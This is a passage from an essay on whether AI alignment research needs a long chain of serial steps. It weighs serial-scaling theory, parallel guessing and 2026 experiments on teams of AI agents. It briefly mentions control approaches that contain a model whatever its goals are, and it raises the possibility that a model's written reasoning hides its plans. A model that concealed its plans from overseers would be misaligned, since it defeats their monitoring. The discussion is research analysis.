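The logical order can also differ from the order of discovery. In Lean, calculus rests on a precise definition of a limit, but mathematicians used calculus for well over a century before they had one. Discovery may also depend on things that the logic doesn't. Li and colleagues note that the library leaves out the analogies, counterexamples and motivating ideas that guide mathematicians. If someone could find a proof only after seeing a certain counterexample, then seeing it was a step in the chain, but the library doesn't include it.

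### Inherently serial problems

Computer scientists have a way to argue that a problem needs many steps however one solves it. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) applies it to machine learning. The paper calls a problem parallel if a circuit can solve it with a width that grows no faster than some power of the input size N and a depth that grows no faster than some power of log N. If the depth grows as the square of the logarithm, for example, an input of a million items needs about 400 layers, while working through the items one at a time would take a million steps. The paper calls any problem that isn't parallel inherently serial.

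One of their examples is Rule 110, a row of cells that are each on or off. Eight simple rules determine each cell's state in the next row from its own current state and those of its two neighbours. As far as anyone knows, the only efficient way to find a cell's state in row N is to compute the rows in order. A million computers could compute a very wide row faster than one could, but they would still need the previous row first.

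This is not quite a proof, because it assumes that some problems that are easy to solve step by step have no fast parallel solution, which nearly all experts believe but nobody has proved. The result also applies only to the hardest cases, so a parallel method might still solve most practical cases or give a good enough approximation.

The analogy with research fails in two ways. First, "inherently serial" describes how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, and alignment is a single problem with no such input. Second, when a question has a fixed answer, someone who guessed it could write it down immediately, so the minimum depth of a research problem depends on what people already know and how well they can guess.

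A proof about computation also assumes a fixed task, but researchers can change the question. Liu and colleagues suggest that in machine learning, a coarser version of a serial problem may need fewer steps and still be useful. Their example is that a computer can quickly tell whether a large number is prime, even though finding its factors is still hard. Similarly, alignment researchers who can't establish what a model's goals are might find a way to keep it from doing serious damage whatever its goals are. That problem could take fewer serial steps, but solving it might not be enough for systems much smarter than their supervisors, and people like Yudkowsky expect that it wouldn't be.

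### Working ahead on guessed answers

People can sometimes replace depth with breadth by guessing. Liu and colleagues note in passing that, for certain serial problems, one could guess the whole sequence of steps and check every step at the same time. The number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the length of the sequence.

Suppose alignment needs four more steps of five years each, and each step has ten possible answers. One team works on the first step while ten teams work on the second, each assuming a different answer to the first. A hundred teams work on the third step and a thousand on the fourth, one for each combination of earlier answers. After five years, the answer to the first step shows which second-step team assumed correctly, that team's answer shows which third-step team did, and so on. The field finishes in five years instead of twenty, but discards the work of 1,107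 of its 1,111 teams.

The number of teams needed at the end of the chain rises quickly.

| Possible answers per step | One unresolved step | Three unresolved steps | Five unresolved steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 million | 10 billion |

Automated researchers make it more practical to work on later steps in advance, with different copies starting from each possible answer to the earlier ones, since a laboratory can start a thousand copies without hiring anyone. But if each step has ten possible answers, covering one more step takes ten times as many copies. If the number of copies doubles every month, the laboratory can cover one more step about every three months.

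Good judgement reduces the effort wasted by working ahead. A single team that works ahead on researchers' favourite answers has a 51% chance of being right about all three steps if the favourites are right 80% of the time, but a 0.1% chance if they are right 10% of the time.

Guessing works best when there are few candidates and each check takes little effort. *ENPIRE* (2026) gave AI agents real robots and a way to reset and score each trial automatically. The agents tested different ideas at the same time and copied one another's successes. Adding more pairs of agents and robots greatly reduced the time they took to find a good training method. *W&D* (2026) found that AI agents searching for information also did better, and needed fewer rounds, when they made several searches at once, especially if they searched broadly at first and narrowed down later. The models could not yet judge for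 themselves how broadly to search.

Some questions in alignment have so few candidate answers that a team can start work on each one without waiting to learn which is right. For example, one team could design safeguards on the assumption that future models' written reasoning will show what they are planning, while another assumes that it won't. But if there were a thousand teams, and the only way to find the right one was for an expert to spend a week judging each team's results, the judging would take one expert about 19 years.

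Guessing does not work when nobody can list the candidates. A physicist asked in 1905 for ten ways to amend Newton's theory of gravity would probably not have included curved spacetime, and a thousand teams could have tried every combination on the list without getting closer to general relativity. If alignment needs new concepts of this kind, as Soares believes, people cannot work ahead until somebody has thought of them.

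### Suggestions for speeding up theorists

Several proposals in the online discussion about parallelizing serial theory work would give theorists more time to think. Other people could cook and mow the lawn for them, find relevant results, or provide on-call tutoring in advanced mathematics. A commenter suggested AI models trained to assist researchers. If all this increased a theorist's useful hours by a quarter, ten years of work would take eight, but the number of steps would stay the same.

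Another proposal was to set up a hundred or a thousand small teams, each with a mathematician, a programmer, a machine learning theorist and a manager, on the assumption that perhaps 1% would succeed. If their chances are independent, a hundred teams have a 63% chance of at least one success, and a thousand are almost certain to have one. The person who started the discussion liked the idea but thought it did not quite answer the question, because each team would still do its own work in series. That objection seems right, though having many teams would help a field that loses most of its time to failed attempts.

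The commenter who proposed the teams also thought that only one pair of researchers in 200 to 1,000 would share a way of thinking about a new problem and get on well enough to make each other more productive. Ten researchers form 45 pairs, so the chance of at least one good match would be between 4% and 20%. A hundred researchers form 4,950 pairs, which would include about 5 to 25 good matches. If such pairs get through each step faster, hiring more researchers could indirectly shorten the time the chain takes, provided that the partners find each other.

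### Growing teams on a fixed problem

Trammell argues that research has a limit on how many workers it can use at once, and he proposes testing this with AI agents. Researchers would give larger and larger populations of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, train more efficiently. Each population would work for the same length of time, which helps to distinguish slowdowns caused by agents getting in one another's way from those caused by running out of easy improvements. Researchers could then see how many agents can work on the problem before extra ones start to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number.

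The same experiment could estimate serial time if researchers also recorded how long each population took to reach a given score. Doubling the number of agents should keep halving the time if labour is the only limit, but the time should level off if a chain of dependent steps is the limit. For example, ten agents might take 30 hours and twenty might take 20 hours. If the time is roughly W/P + S, where P is the number of agents, W is the work that can be divided among them and S is the serial time, then W is 200 agent-hours and S is 10 hours. Even a thousand agents would then take a little over 10 hours. Time lost to coordination would distort the estimate.

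Several studies from 2026 come close to this design, though with small numbers of agents. *AutoScientists* (2026) projected that nine agents would finish 3.25 times as fast as two, at similar quality. Most of that gain came from going from two agents to four, and going from four to nine made the work only 1.25 times as fast. In a separate measurement, running each experiment on four chips instead of one made it 2.18 times as fast on average. That is the speedup Amdahl's law gives if about 28% of the time could not be divided.

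*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) varied both agents and time. The agents entered 30 machine learning competitions, and the score is the average percentage of human entrants they beat.

| Agents | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Eight agents working for three hours did about as well as one agent working for 24 hours, which fits the view that only total labour matters. But after the first day, eight agents did no better than four, while both teams kept improving with more time. That fits a chain of steps, or at least a limit on how many agents the system can use.

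Eight agents that didn't build on one another's solutions scored 65.2 after 72 hours, hardly better than a single agent. This suggests that good solutions in these competitions depend on earlier ones, and that making more independent attempts doesn't substitute for building on them.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula to their results that predicts the score from the number of agents and the time. It fits well, but they chose a form in which enough agents can approach a perfect score in any length of time. By this formula, about 670,000 agents could achieve in one hour what eight agents achieve in 72. This can't be right for the competitions that involve training runs lasting hours. The formula can't be evidence against a minimum time, because they chose a form without one.

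*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) tested the largest teams. Agents had 12 hours for each of 12 tasks, including writing fast code for chips and formalizing a proof. On the four tasks used to test very large teams, a team of 100 did worse than a team of 64. The best result from ten separate teams of ten beat the team of 100 by 8% to 30%.

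There was a limit to how many agents could usefully work together, as Trammell expects, but the tools may have caused it. The agents shared their findings on a forum, and those in the largest teams saw an index of only the newest and unread posts. They also tended to copy one another and converge on one solution. Wang and colleagues ran each large team size only one to five times per task, so the exact size at which teams stop improving is uncertain.

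Working together mattered most in the proof task. The best of 100 independent agents scored 19 out of 100, while the best of ten teams of ten scored about 55. The independent agents worked for 12 hours, but that did not make up for their lack of access to one another's results.

On another task, agents working alone scored an average of 52.0 after six hours and only 52.7 after twelve. Two agents sharing their findings for six hours, which is the same amount of labour as one agent working for twelve, raised the average by 5.4 points. An agent that has stopped making progress is not completing further steps in a chain, however long it runs, so this result supports the labour view less than it appears to.

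*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) found the same kind of stagnation. Four parallel agents did better than one on three of four tasks, but no better on the fourth, which, like Trammell's example, involved training a small language model. Even agents that communicated slowed down as their sessions grew longer. On one task, a team that periodically discarded its sessions finished 15% ahead of parallel agents that kept theirs. This is a little like Soares's claim that a new generation can see past the concepts its teachers were attached to, except that the agents can start afresh without years of training.

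Tests on questions with definite answers favour depth more clearly. *Deep Researcher with Sequential Plan Reflection and Candidates Crossover* (2026) cites a study in which sequential reasoning beat parallel attempts in 95.6% of the configurations tested. Liu and colleagues report that on mathematics problems, one long chain of reasoning beats a majority vote among shorter chains using the same total computation. In these comparisons, the parallel attempts are combined only by a vote at the end. They lack two things that helped the agent teams, which are shared partial results and a reliable way to identify the correct answer.

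All of these tasks take hours or days and have a score or a correct answer, like the problems in Anthropic's experiments. A closer test of Soares's view would take a problem that people solved by inventing a new concept and give it to models trained only on text from before that invention. Researchers could then compare ten, a thousand and a hundred thousand agents over the same few weeks. If only the largest populations found the concept, that would favour the labour view. If no population found it in a few weeks but a small one did after a year, that would favour Soares. If none ever found it, we would learn little about depth, because the models might not be good enough.
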